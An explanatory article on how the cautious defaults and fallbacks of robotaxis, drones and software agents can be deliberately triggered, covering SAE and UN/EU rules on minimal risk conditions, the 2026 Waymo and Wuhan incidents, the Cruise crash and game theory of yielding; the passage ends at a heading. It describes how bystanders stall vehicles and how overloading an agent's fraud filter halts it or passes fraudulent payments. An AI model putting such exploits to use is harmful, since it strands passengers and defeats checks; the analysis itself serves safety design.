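# How the cautious defaults and fallbacks of autonomous agents can be exploited

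## What are default and fallback behaviors, and what makes one exploitable?

Driverless cars, drones and software agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) regularly encounter situations their designers did not foresee, so designers program them to respond cautiously by yielding, stopping, landing, refusing or waiting for a human. These responses prevent a lot of harm, but they are predictable, and people can trigger them on purpose. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco held a driverless Waymo taxi in place for about six minutes by staying close to it while he punched its windows and threatened to kill the three passengers. Waymo's support staff told the passengers by phone that they would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a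 New York Times report.

### Who drives, and who acts when the driving stops

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *J3016* (2021) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road and responding to what is on it, but not choosing the destination. An ADS usually works only inside an operational design domain (ODD), which *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes as the conditions engineers designed it for, including places, weather, times of day and types of road. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city in any weather short of heavy snow.

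J3016 sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who has to act when the system cannot continue. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person has to stay ready to take over on request; SAE's example is a feature that handles traffic jams on freeways. If that person does not respond, the car may stop in its lane. At Level 4 the ADS has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, and the passengers can be asleep. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), treats the level as a kind of promise: a developer who calls a feature Level 4, unlike one who calls it Level 3, promises that it will reliably reach a reasonable stopping place without human help.

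The stopped state is the minimal risk condition (MRC), and the maneuver that leads to it is the minimal risk maneuver (MRM). Kröger and Brettin stress that an MRC is only the least risky state available at that moment and may still be quite risky.

Robotaxis also have remote assistance, in which distant humans answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the distant human steers and brakes. SAE added both terms in 2021 (SAE International, 2021). The vehicle does not have to follow a remote assistant's advice. Many Waymo cars stopped in intersections and travel lanes after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the assistants may have had nothing to recommend that the cars' software would accept. He also wrote that a car is arguably Level 3 if it just pauses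 in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not.

### Default behavior is not fallback

A default behavior is what a system does in ordinary operation whenever a given cue appears. A fallback is what it does when it fails, reaches its design limits or cannot decide how to continue. With autonomous cars, people often confuse the two because a bystander sees a stopped car in either case.

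A car that stops for a pedestrian is driving normally, because responding to objects is part of the driving task. SAE International's standard counts crash avoidance among the ordinary functions of an automated driving system. A car that abandons its trip because a sensor has failed is in fallback. An earlier edition of the standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), describes driving and fallback as distinct functions and says that a system that can perform one cannot necessarily perform the other.

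Nothing in the accounts of the January attack suggests that the taxi had failed or left its ODD. It stood still because a person was close to it, as its engineers intended. Spare sensors, backup power and a better way of finding the hard shoulder would improve the fallback, but they would not have helped the three people inside.

A default that lasts long enough can still turn into a fallback. Kröger and Brettin note that regulations call for an MRM when the ADS is "stuck", as well as when it fails or reaches the edge of its ODD. They also list nearly 30 reasons for an MRM. Many are internal, such as a software error or a power failure, but a stranger can cause others, such as objects on the roadway, traffic violations by other people, traffic jams and a lost radio connection.

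### Yielding, halting and deferring

Cautious responses also differ in what the machine does with its task. It can yield, giving way and carrying on once the way is clear. It can halt, abandoning the task. Or it can defer, asking a human and waiting for an answer.

| Response | Car | Drone | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | Waits for a pedestrian to leave the lane | Hovers until another aircraft has passed | Waits while another program edits a file |
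| Halting | Pulls over after a sensor failure | Lands when its battery runs low | Refuses a request that resembles a harmful one |
| Deferring | Asks remote assistance to confirm a choice at a dark traffic light | Asks its operator to approve a landing spot | Asks the user before making a payment |

These categories can include both defaults and fallbacks. Yielding is nearly always a default. Halting is usually a fallback in a vehicle, but a software agent's refusal is a default, because the agent is working normally and refuses in response to a cue in the request. Deferring can be either. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and occasionally ask for a confirmation check first, according to a company statement that Smith quotes.

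What an attacker has to do depends on how the response ends. An attacker has to stay near a yielding car, because it moves again when they leave, but a halted machine may remain halted after they have gone. Deferring to a human ends when the human replies, so how well it works depends on staffing and on the instructions the staff follow. In the January attack, the passengers did reach a human, who applied the same rule as the car. They got away because bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him, and he wandered far enough from the taxi for it to drive off.

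### When is a cautious response exploitable?

A response is exploitable when its trigger is easy to produce, the response is predictable, the system can't tell a real trigger from a staged one, and the harm falls on someone other than the attacker.

A person can make a self-driving car stop by standing in front of it, which takes no equipment or skill. The main deterrent used to be the danger of being run over, and that danger falls as cars get better at stopping. Making this default safer therefore also makes it easier to abuse, and nobody wants to solve that by making cars worse at stopping.

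A robotaxi's response to being blocked is more predictable than a human driver's. An attacker can't be sure whether a human driver will wait, reverse, honk, or drive off, but can be fairly sure what a driverless car will do. KQED reported that two men in San Francisco stood in front of a woman's Waymo and asked for her phone number, a tactic that works only if the car reliably stays put.

A staged trigger can be fake or real. Some are false signals that the sensors accept as genuine, and better sensing might expose them. But a man who stands in the road to stop a car is really there, and the car would injure him if it drove forward. Only his purpose distinguishes him from any other pedestrian. Even if the software could read that purpose perfectly, it would still have to decide what to do next, and driving at him is not obviously right. Better perception can therefore remove the first kind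 of exploit but have almost no effect on the second.

When an attacker stalls a taxi, the passengers, the drivers stuck behind it and the company that runs the fleet bear the consequences. The trick would lose most of its appeal if the attacker bore them instead. For example, a passenger who stalls their own taxi for no reason mostly wastes their own time.

A response can meet all four conditions and still see little abuse, because abuse also depends on motive, penalties and what there is to gain. Fire alarms meet all four. Anyone can pull one, the building empties in a predictable way, the bell rings the same for a prank as for a fire, and the evacuation disrupts everyone else. Cities keep fire alarms anyway because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm and most people have no wish to set one off.

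### Traps that need no adversary

Many of the worst stops so far were not caused by an attacker. On July 4, 2026, as crowds and cars filled San Francisco for the fireworks, Waymo vehicles stopped in travel lanes. Mayor Daniel Lurie complained to the state that they ended up "blocking key streets and ultimately bringing traffic to a standstill" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Waymo responded that its cars had served other large events successfully. No one alleged sabotage. Barmann also describes a deliberate case from May, in which two vandals attacked an immobilized Waymo for about ten minutes with a passenger in the front seat.

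Accidental and deliberate causes of a stuck self-driving car call for different evidence. Engineers can use records of ordinary driving to estimate how often a sensor fails or a crowd blocks a street. Those records are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker picks the place and time and repeats whatever worked before. A failure that happens by accident once in a million miles may happen every evening on the same corner if someone wants to cause it. Accidents still help in judging the danger of attacks, since they show how long a vehicle stays stuck and who suffers for it, but potential attackers can learn the same things from them.

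### Four ways to fail

Engineers have their own terms for what happens after something breaks, and they have not used them consistently. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, reviewed the literature, found conflicting definitions and proposed a cleaner set. Theirs starts from the safe state, a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For any combination of faults *f*, they give the system a value *o*(*f*):

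- *o*(*f*) = 1 if it is in a safe state and still provides its function
- *o*(*f*) = 0 if it is in a safe state but has ceased to provide its function
- *o*(*f*) = −1 in every other case

A fail-safe system has the value 0 and stays safe by shutting down. A fail-operational system has the value 1 and still meets its specification. Stolte and colleagues call a system fail-degraded if it continues safely but falls short of its specification. Their example is an electronic steering system with two motors. When one motor develops a fault, it stops producing torque, so that motor is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the required torque alone, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. In a car with only one motor, the same shutdown would cause a loss of steering.

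The labels always refer to particular faults, and one combination of faults that the designers did not cover is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. A man standing in front of the car is not a fault, so *f* is empty in this scheme and the car counts as "operational". Stolte and colleagues state that their definitions presume a sufficient specification, so this is not a mistake, but an engineer could still show that a car meets every requirement in the scheme while a stranger is blocking it.

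A check fails open if it lets an action proceed when it can't give an answer, and fails closed if it blocks the action. An electric lock that releases in a power cut fails open, and one that stays locked fails closed. Neither is safe in general, because failing open suits a fire exit but would be a poor choice for a vault. Suppose a software agent consults a fraud filter before it sends a payment, and the filter times out. If the agent fails closed, it holds the payment, and anyone who can overload the filter can stop the agent's work. If it fails open, it sends the payment, and anyone who can overload the filter can get a fraudulent payment approved. An attacker can exploit either design by overloading the filter, so the designer's choice determines only the kind of damage.

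### Safety, availability and the elevated highway

All these terms depend on a distinction between safety, meaning that nobody comes to harm, and availability, meaning that the service works when someone wants it. A car locked in a garage is very safe but unavailable. Fail-safe design gives up availability to keep safety. This is a good tradeoff for many machines, such as a washing machine, where stopping mid-cycle is an inconvenience at worst.

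Stopping is a safe fallback only if the vehicle is safe where it stops, and on an elevated highway it often is not. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (Reuters, 2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. Some stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, 2026). One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that the doors would open, but Lu stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

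Lu's car was no longer taking him anywhere, and he was much less safe because it had become an obstacle in fast traffic that he could not sensibly leave. Police reported no injuries that night, but Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, and Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind. Lu's car eventually pulled off the main carriageway after the in-car emergency system responded, which suggests that it had been physically able to move.

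Kröger and Brettin reach a similar view from the engineering side. They write that engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe, because surrounding traffic is moving so much faster, and that there should be a strong incentive to get the car to the shoulder or back into the flow of traffic. But moving it is also dangerous. A damaged car may swerve into the next lane, the remote operator's connection may drop halfway, and drivers who have got used to a stationary car may not expect it to start. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it, even though both carry an unacceptable risk.

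## What do driving standards and laws require when a vehicle cannot continue?

Under the rules on fallback, a driving system that detects a failure or reaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for begins a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) and stops in a minimal risk condition (MRC). A person or the software then decides whether the vehicle may move again. The rules are fairly precise about the first steps but vague about this last one, which is where passengers get stuck.

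These texts differ in legal force. J3016 is a vocabulary and is binding only if a law or contract adopts it. Manufacturers follow the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to show that they have kept up with good engineering practice. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, using EU rules or rules that governments negotiate at a United Nations forum. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and California also requires its own permits.

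### What starts the maneuver?

Under J3016, either a failure that affects driving performance or an exit from the operational design domain (ODD) triggers fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also tolerates a brief exit from the ODD when conditions change suddenly, for example when lane lines disappear from view.

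The main EU text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an MRM after a disabling failure, at the edge of the ODD, and also after a traffic accident involving the vehicle. Manufacturers must also give passengers a way to request an MRM and a way to get out once the vehicle has stopped. Anyone on board can therefore stop the car, which is sensible for a passenger who is ill or frightened.

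UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 features, mainly for motorways. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Under the original version, the car slowed to a stop in its own lane, but later amendments permit it to change lanes.

California's definition, in section 227.02 of the state's vehicle regulations, is looser. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) paraphrases it as a low-risk operating condition that the vehicle defaults to when the ADS fails or a human driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has since updated its rules to improve accountability, public safety and coordination with first responders,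 according to a May 2026 headline in *Autonomous Vehicle International*.

Under the EU rules, the car should also aim to brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared unless the failure is severe, and it must warn its occupants and other road users. At that rate, a car takes about 24 meters to stop from 50 km/h and about 96 meters from 100 km/h. Gentle braking gives the driver behind more time to react, but it does not make every stop safe. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another car behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without analyzing the surroundings should not be called an MRM, even if it ends safely.

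Brettin and colleagues also found a gap in the sequence. When a remote human guides an ADS through a construction site outside its ODD, the connection may fail halfway. The human can then no longer help, and the ADS is somewhere it was not designed to drive, so neither can be relied on for a proper MRM. J3016 does not directly address this case. They would allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still carry out an MRM by itself, using a separate system if necessary.

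### Where may the vehicle stop?

J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but it doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. ISO 23793-1:2024, a standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, distinguishes stops in a lane from stops on the road shoulder. Kröger and Brettin report that a draft second part would set minimum requirements and tests for shoulder stops. The EU regulation requires a standstill in "the safest possible place", taking surrounding traffic and the road into account. It sets no minimum for how safe that place must be, so a live lane qualifies if the car can't stop anywhere else.

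This is harder to follow because J3016 also has a "failure mitigation strategy", which is what the vehicle does when the ADS can no longer achieve an MRC. The standard's example is stopping in the lane. Two cars could therefore be stopped in the same lane with their hazard lights flashing, one in an MRC and the other not, and a bystander could not tell which was which.

China's requirement is more concrete. Its mandatory standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, requires Level 3 systems to be able to change lanes during an MRM, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

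The UN's new global rules, by contrast, require a vehicle to move to an MRC by itself if a human who is supposed to take over fails to respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. The rules separate features that need a human ready to take over from features that do not. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted them on June 24, 2026. They come as two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because governments belong to different vehicle agreements. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

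In these rules, MRC stands for "mitigated risk condition". The drafters were still removing the old term in May 2026, when they replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Smith had warned that J3016 might make the same change, which he called unfortunate, but engineers were still citing the 2021 edition, with the older term, in 2026. "Minimal" suggests that nothing safer was available, while "mitigated" means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. The new term arguably describes a car stopped in a fast lane more accurately, but it also sets a lower standard for the manufacturer.

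The UN rules specify when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the guidance's examples range from stopping in the lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot.

Manufacturers must report to regulators when an automated driving system fails to reach a minimal risk condition that it needed to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in an April 2026 proposal that manufacturers need not report a minimal risk condition reached in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. On this reading, a car that stops just past a blind bend has completed its fallback successfully, and its manufacturer has nothing to report.

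### Who decides when it may leave?

ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to interact with the system before it resumes driving. The EU regulation lets the vehicle leave once self-checks by the automated driving system, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the minimal risk manoeuvre is gone, so an EU-approved car can restart without a human. This saves time and staff, but it depends on the self-checks being correct. Requiring a human avoids that risk but makes every stopped car wait for someone's attention, as many Waymo cars did in San Francisco's blackout. Under UN Regulation 157, the driver is in the car, and the car may not set off again without the driver's input.

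Under EU rules, the operator may not drive the stationary vehicle, but may confirm a maneuver it proposes or ask it to creep to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h (100 meters a minute). Kröger and Brettin describe the German and Swiss ordinances. Germany's lets the operator choose among the vehicle's proposals, or suggest another maneuver if the vehicle asks for one. The ADS then has to accept the suggestion, although the operator can deactivate the ADS if necessary. In Switzerland, if the ADS cannot leave the MRC by itself, only a driver on the spot may move the vehicle.

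They found very little beyond that. The rules do not cover what happens to a vehicle whose fault nobody can clear on the spot, or one that can still drive but has lost, for instance, its backup power. The EU leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper to the UN group listing open questions about the definition of the MRC and the duties that follow it. A British paper the following month raised possible new requirements for what an ADS should do when expected remote support does not arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN had adopted its rules before taking up that question.

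Kröger and Brettin took five of their nearly 30 reasons for an MRM and traced what might happen after each, as a series of yes-or-no branches, to see what the missing rules would have to cover. They worked in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. In most cases the vehicle stopped safely. In some it would have kept driving in breach of the traffic rules or its own design, and many branches ended with the vehicle returning to traffic temporarily, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The exercise assigned no probabilities, so it cannot show how common these outcomes would be, but it does show how much the operator has to decide. The operator also sees the scene mainly through the stranded car's sensors, which may be what failed.

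The EU's release condition creates a difficulty when a person causes the stop. Suppose a man blocks a car until it stops waiting and enters an MRC. The car may leave only when the cause of the stop has gone, and the man can stay as long as he likes. Keeping the car stopped is reasonable while he is in front of it, but less so if he has moved to the passenger's window and the road ahead is clear. Even then, a self-check might treat him as still part of the original problem.

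### Should an MRC have a floor?

Smith has argued since 2022 that the definition needs a minimum. In an article for Stanford CIS, he distinguishes two kinds of MRC. The *attainable* MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach given all its constraints, including those of the ADS. The *expected* MRC is the state it should reach given the condition of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, ignoring any limits of the ADS. His proposed minimum is a stop outside the travel lanes, unless the vehicle's mechanical condition or its surroundings prevent one. If the attainable state falls short of the expected one, the ADS has failed.

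Smith illustrates this with a broken driveshaft, a blizzard and a deer strike. The table also includes the Wuhan outage and the January attack on the Waymo passengers, both from 2026.

| What happens | Attainable | Expected | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
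| A deer strike destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |
| A system failure halts a robotaxi on an elevated road | Stop in lane | Leave the travel lanes if the road allows it | Yes |
| A man stands in front of a robotaxi | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |

Smith argues that without a floor on what counts as an MRC, the definition of Level 4 is circular. Level 4 means that the ADS reaches an MRC without human help, but if an MRC is whatever state that particular ADS can manage, every ADS that can stop reaches one. A car designed only to brake in its lane would then be Level 4, even though that is the classic description of a Level 3 car whose driver has not responded. This would blur the distinction between the two levels, which SAE International had presented the 2021 edition as clarifying. A floor would also prevent a bad design from lowering the standard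 it has to meet. A car without adequate backup power would still have to reach the shoulder when its main supply failed, and its inability to do so would count against it.

The same reasoning lies behind Smith's remark that a car which merely pauses in a live lane to wait for remote assistance is arguably Level 3. The level depends on the car's state while it waits, not on whether it asks for advice, since remote assistance under J3016 is meant to help when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The car is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a proper MRC. But if it stands where a human driver would not, it depends on a human to get it to an acceptable level of risk, as a Level 3 car does.

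Smith concedes that it is hard to say where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from scratch to drive itself. But J3016's definition of failure mitigation already makes this distinction, so the difficulty is not new. Smith also accepts that engineers design for occasional failures, and that a car that fails to reach the expected MRC was not necessarily badly made or wrongly classified.

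One argument for leaving the term flexible is that roads and failures vary. Many city streets have no shoulder, and a car with damaged steering may be safest stopping where it is. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which lobbies for carmakers, argued more broadly in its comments on the draft UN rules that regulators should define safety objectives and let manufacturers choose how to meet them. The UN forum took a similar approach. Its rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, documented safety arguments and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

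When staff at the California Public Utilities Commission proposed that companies report every MRC, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox objected that state rules require them to build this feature and that using it doesn't always mean something is wrong. The commission defined a separate reportable event instead. The companies had a point, because if regulators hold every MRC against a company, it has a reason to make its cars keep driving when they should stop.

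Most of this is compatible with Smith's proposal, because his floor does not apply when the road or the vehicle's mechanics make a better stop impossible. It does not excuse a limitation in the ADS, and it is hard to see why a safety rule should. Without a floor, a company can satisfy the definition with a vehicle that stops almost anywhere. But the floor would do little about deliberate obstruction. A man standing in front of a car is part of its surroundings, so the expected MRC falls to match what the car can do, and the passengers are no better off.

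### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A 2023 crash in San Francisco provides a better argument for flexibility. On the night of October 2, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed with the federal road safety regulator that November, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. It dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

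The other driver caused the first collision, and the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the second, but its fallback caused the dragging. Most people would want a car to pull over after a minor side impact, since this clears the lane and helps prevent a second crash, but the software applied that response to the wrong kind of collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary after a crash of this kind. The company estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

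A minimum requirement like Smith's would not have required the car to move, because a person under the car is a good reason not to. But a rule that favors the shoulder gives engineers a reason to make pulling over the usual response, and the crash shows how much the safety of that response depends on the car's perception. The EU regulation creates some of the same risk. After an accident, it requires the ADS to aim to stop and then to aim to perform an MRM. The wording does not require the car to move again if it has already stopped in the safest place, but the ADS has to determine correctly that it has.

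The draft UN rules called for the opposite after a collision, "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. A car that followed this rule would not have dragged anyone. The Alliance objected that the rule seems to assume an agent will be nearby, when emergency response times vary widely across the United States. After a light bump on a motorway, the car could be stopped in a live traffic lane for a long time. If a deliberate tap from another car counts as a collision, an attacker could also tap a robotaxi, drive away and leave it waiting for an official to release it.

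### When is a stop acceptable?

Kröger and Brettin also ask whether the risk that remains after a stop is acceptable. Even the least risky stop available can be too risky, and the definition of an MRC does not rule this out. A stop can also become less acceptable with time. A shoulder that was safe in light traffic may not be safe an hour later, and it may not have room if several cars from one fleet need it at once.

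For judging acceptability they draw on a 2021 paper by Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues, which takes three things into account: how often MRMs occur, how risky the stopping place is, and how often or how quickly someone resolves the stop. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Let *f* be the number of MRMs per kilometer, *r* the risk per minute in the stopping place, and *T* the average number of minutes before the stop is resolved. The added risk per kilometer is then roughly

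*f* × *r* × *T*

This formula is a simplification, since the risk probably changes from minute to minute, but it shows the tradeoffs. A company that halves its stops but takes twice as long to clear each one has not reduced the overall risk. A stop in a fast lane may be tolerable if it almost never happens and lasts a minute, but intolerable if a control room needs two hours to respond.

An attacker can raise all three quantities at once by causing extra stops, making them happen in a tunnel or on a blind bend, and staying nearby to prolong them.

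Kröger and Brettin suggest that if an MRM in some place would end in an unacceptable stop, perhaps the vehicle should not drive there, even though it can. Designers would then exclude that road from the ODD. This is a serious restriction for an elevated road without a shoulder, because the car may be able to drive it well on almost every trip. Kröger and Brettin also suggest letting the car continue a little further to a better spot, but this takes longer and has its own risks, as the Cruise crash showed.

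### Does any rule cover a fallback triggered on purpose?

Car engineers use separate standards for different kinds of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers dangerous behavior by systems that have no fault, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in strong glare, and it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks on the vehicle's electronic systems. A person who steps in front of a working car to hold it there does not fit well into any of these standards, because the car has no fault and the person has not touched its electronics.

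ISO 21448 comes closest to covering a man who blocks a taxi, but its scope excludes feature abuse, its term for deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. A manufacturer could reasonably classify the blocking as feature abuse and leave it out of the analysis. Another could classify it as foreseeable misuse, since it is now easy to foresee. Even the second manufacturer would get limited help, because the passengers' trouble begins once the taxi has stopped, and Kröger and Brettin observe that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 cover the driving situation only up to standstill.

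The EU regulation is broader because its definition of operational safety includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by "the vehicle occupants and other road users", which plausibly covers a pedestrian who blocks a car on purpose. The manufacturer must show that such hazards do not create an unreasonable risk. But the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. A robotaxi could be worse than a human driver at escaping an attacker and still pass because it crashes less often. The regulation also forbids valuing the lives of people outside the vehicle less than those of people inside, so a manufacturer could not solve the problem by having the car push through anyone blocking it.

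One recent provision does deal with misuse directly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. When the system recognizes misuse, the vehicle must go straight to an MRC. This is probably right in a car park, where an empty car stopped between parking bays is mainly a nuisance. On a public street, the same rule would let a person stop the car by deliberately misusing it.

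Kröger and Brettin's list of reasons for a minimal risk maneuver (MRM) includes deliberate causes, such as violent interventions by occupants and malicious cyberattacks on traffic management. But the list sorts causes by whether they are failures, limits of the operational design domain (ODD) or things the designers did not consider, so it treats a mattress that fell off a truck the same as one that someone dragged into the road. That is fine for choosing the first maneuver, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to do next, because someone who blocked the road deliberately can do it again.

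Cybersecurity rules cover some attacks that force a car to stop. The British paper of September 2026 lists remote termination, a command that disables ADS features until someone rescinds it, among the reasons for an MRC. Someone who stole the right credentials could use that command to stop cars remotely, and the EU addresses this kind of attack by requiring protection of the ADS from unauthorized access under UN Regulation 155. It is less clear that these rules cover false signals to the sensors, because an attacker can deceive the car without accessing any of its systems.

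Some rules work against stopping too readily. The EU regulation requires the ADS to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow, and the draft UN regulation has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafters were still revising the guidance for that provision in May 2026. These duties apply to the car's ordinary driving. They might discourage a design that brakes for every plastic bag, but they help little when the obstacle is a person.

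The EU regulation requires the vehicle to store the time and place of each MRM and, where appropriate, the reason for it. These records could reveal a pattern, such as ten unexplained stops on one corner. But a car that waits for a pedestrian is following its default behavior and may never begin an MRM, so someone could hold it for six minutes without creating an MRM record. California's separate category depends on how long the stop lasts and whether the car needs outside help, so it can include a stop that began as a routine one.

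## Why does a vehicle that always yields invite people to take advantage of it?

People who often meet driverless cars that give way to everyone can learn that it is safe to go first. Whether they do go first depends on what they save by going and what they risk. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, quantifies that tradeoff.

### Chicken, with time as the currency

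In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must choose whether to swerve. Both want the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. A car and a pedestrian whose paths cross are in a similar position, since each benefits from going first, but waiting is much better than colliding.

Suppose that each side loses 5 seconds if it yields, whatever the other does, and that a collision is as bad for each as losing 100 seconds. (The time the car loses is its passengers' time.) A real collision would be far worse, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow.

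| | Pedestrian yields | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car yields | Each loses 5 | Car loses 5, pedestrian loses 0 |
| Car goes | Car loses 0, pedestrian loses 5 | Each loses 100 |

If the car always yields, the pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting and nothing by going, so the pedestrian should always go. If the car never yields, the pedestrian should always wait. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

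In another equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the car goes with probability *p*, a pedestrian who goes loses 100*p* seconds on average, and one who yields loses 5. These losses are equal when *p* = 5/100, and the same calculation applies to the car. Each side therefore goes 5% of the time, and both go in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of encounters, or one in 400.

In this game, a car that sometimes goes is no better off than one that always yields. Its expected loss is 5 seconds either way, because the rare crashes cancel out the time it gains by going. The pedestrian is worse off, losing 5 seconds on average instead of none, and both sides wait in about 90% of encounters.

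Real encounters last several seconds, so both sides have time to adjust. Suppose each side can slow down slightly before the last moment. If only one does, it loses 2 seconds and the other passes. If both do, each loses 1 second before they play the original game, and if neither does, they play it without that delay. In the mixed equilibrium, each side keeps going at this early step with probability 2/3. The average loss falls from 5 seconds to about 3.3. The two sides reach the dangerous last step in five encounters out of nine, so the collision rate drops to about 0.14%.

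An extra step therefore makes the contest safer and reduces the time lost. But a car that always eased off at the early step would lose only 2 seconds, so in any single encounter it still loses less time by yielding. However, pedestrians would then lose nothing by stepping out. If the car sometimes goes, stepping out loses the pedestrian 3.3 seconds on average, and anyone who could wait for a gap in less time than that would do better to wait. With these numbers, sometimes going saves the car time overall only if the risk deters more than 40% of the people who would otherwise have stepped out. The case against always yielding therefore depends on how many people it encourages to step out, which arithmetic alone can't determine.

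### The freezing robot problem

If enough people go first, the car stops making progress. Researchers call this the freezing robot problem, but Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, originally used the term for a planning failure that didn't depend on people taking advantage. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might walk and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. Once the crowd is dense enough, no such path exists, so the robot stops or makes pointless and sometimes dangerous detours.

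Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better prediction alone would not keep a robot from freezing in a crowd. Precise forecasts leave the robot more open floor than vague ones, but even a robot that knew exactly where everyone was heading would freeze in front of people walking shoulder to shoulder, because their current paths leave no gap. Humans get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that treats people as moving obstacles cannot plan on their making room.

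Trautman tested robot navigation through crowds in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. At densities close to one person per square meter, a planner that modeled people and the robot as making room for each other did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Trautman's robot got stuck because its planner didn't sufficiently account for people's willingness to let it pass. In the game of Chicken, a robot gets stuck because people are unwilling to let it pass and know they don't have to. On both accounts, a robot should sometimes count on people giving way, but courtesy is enough in a cafeteria, whereas Chicken requires some risk. Much of the later argument depends on which account better describes a city street.

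### Millard-Ball's city of confident pedestrians

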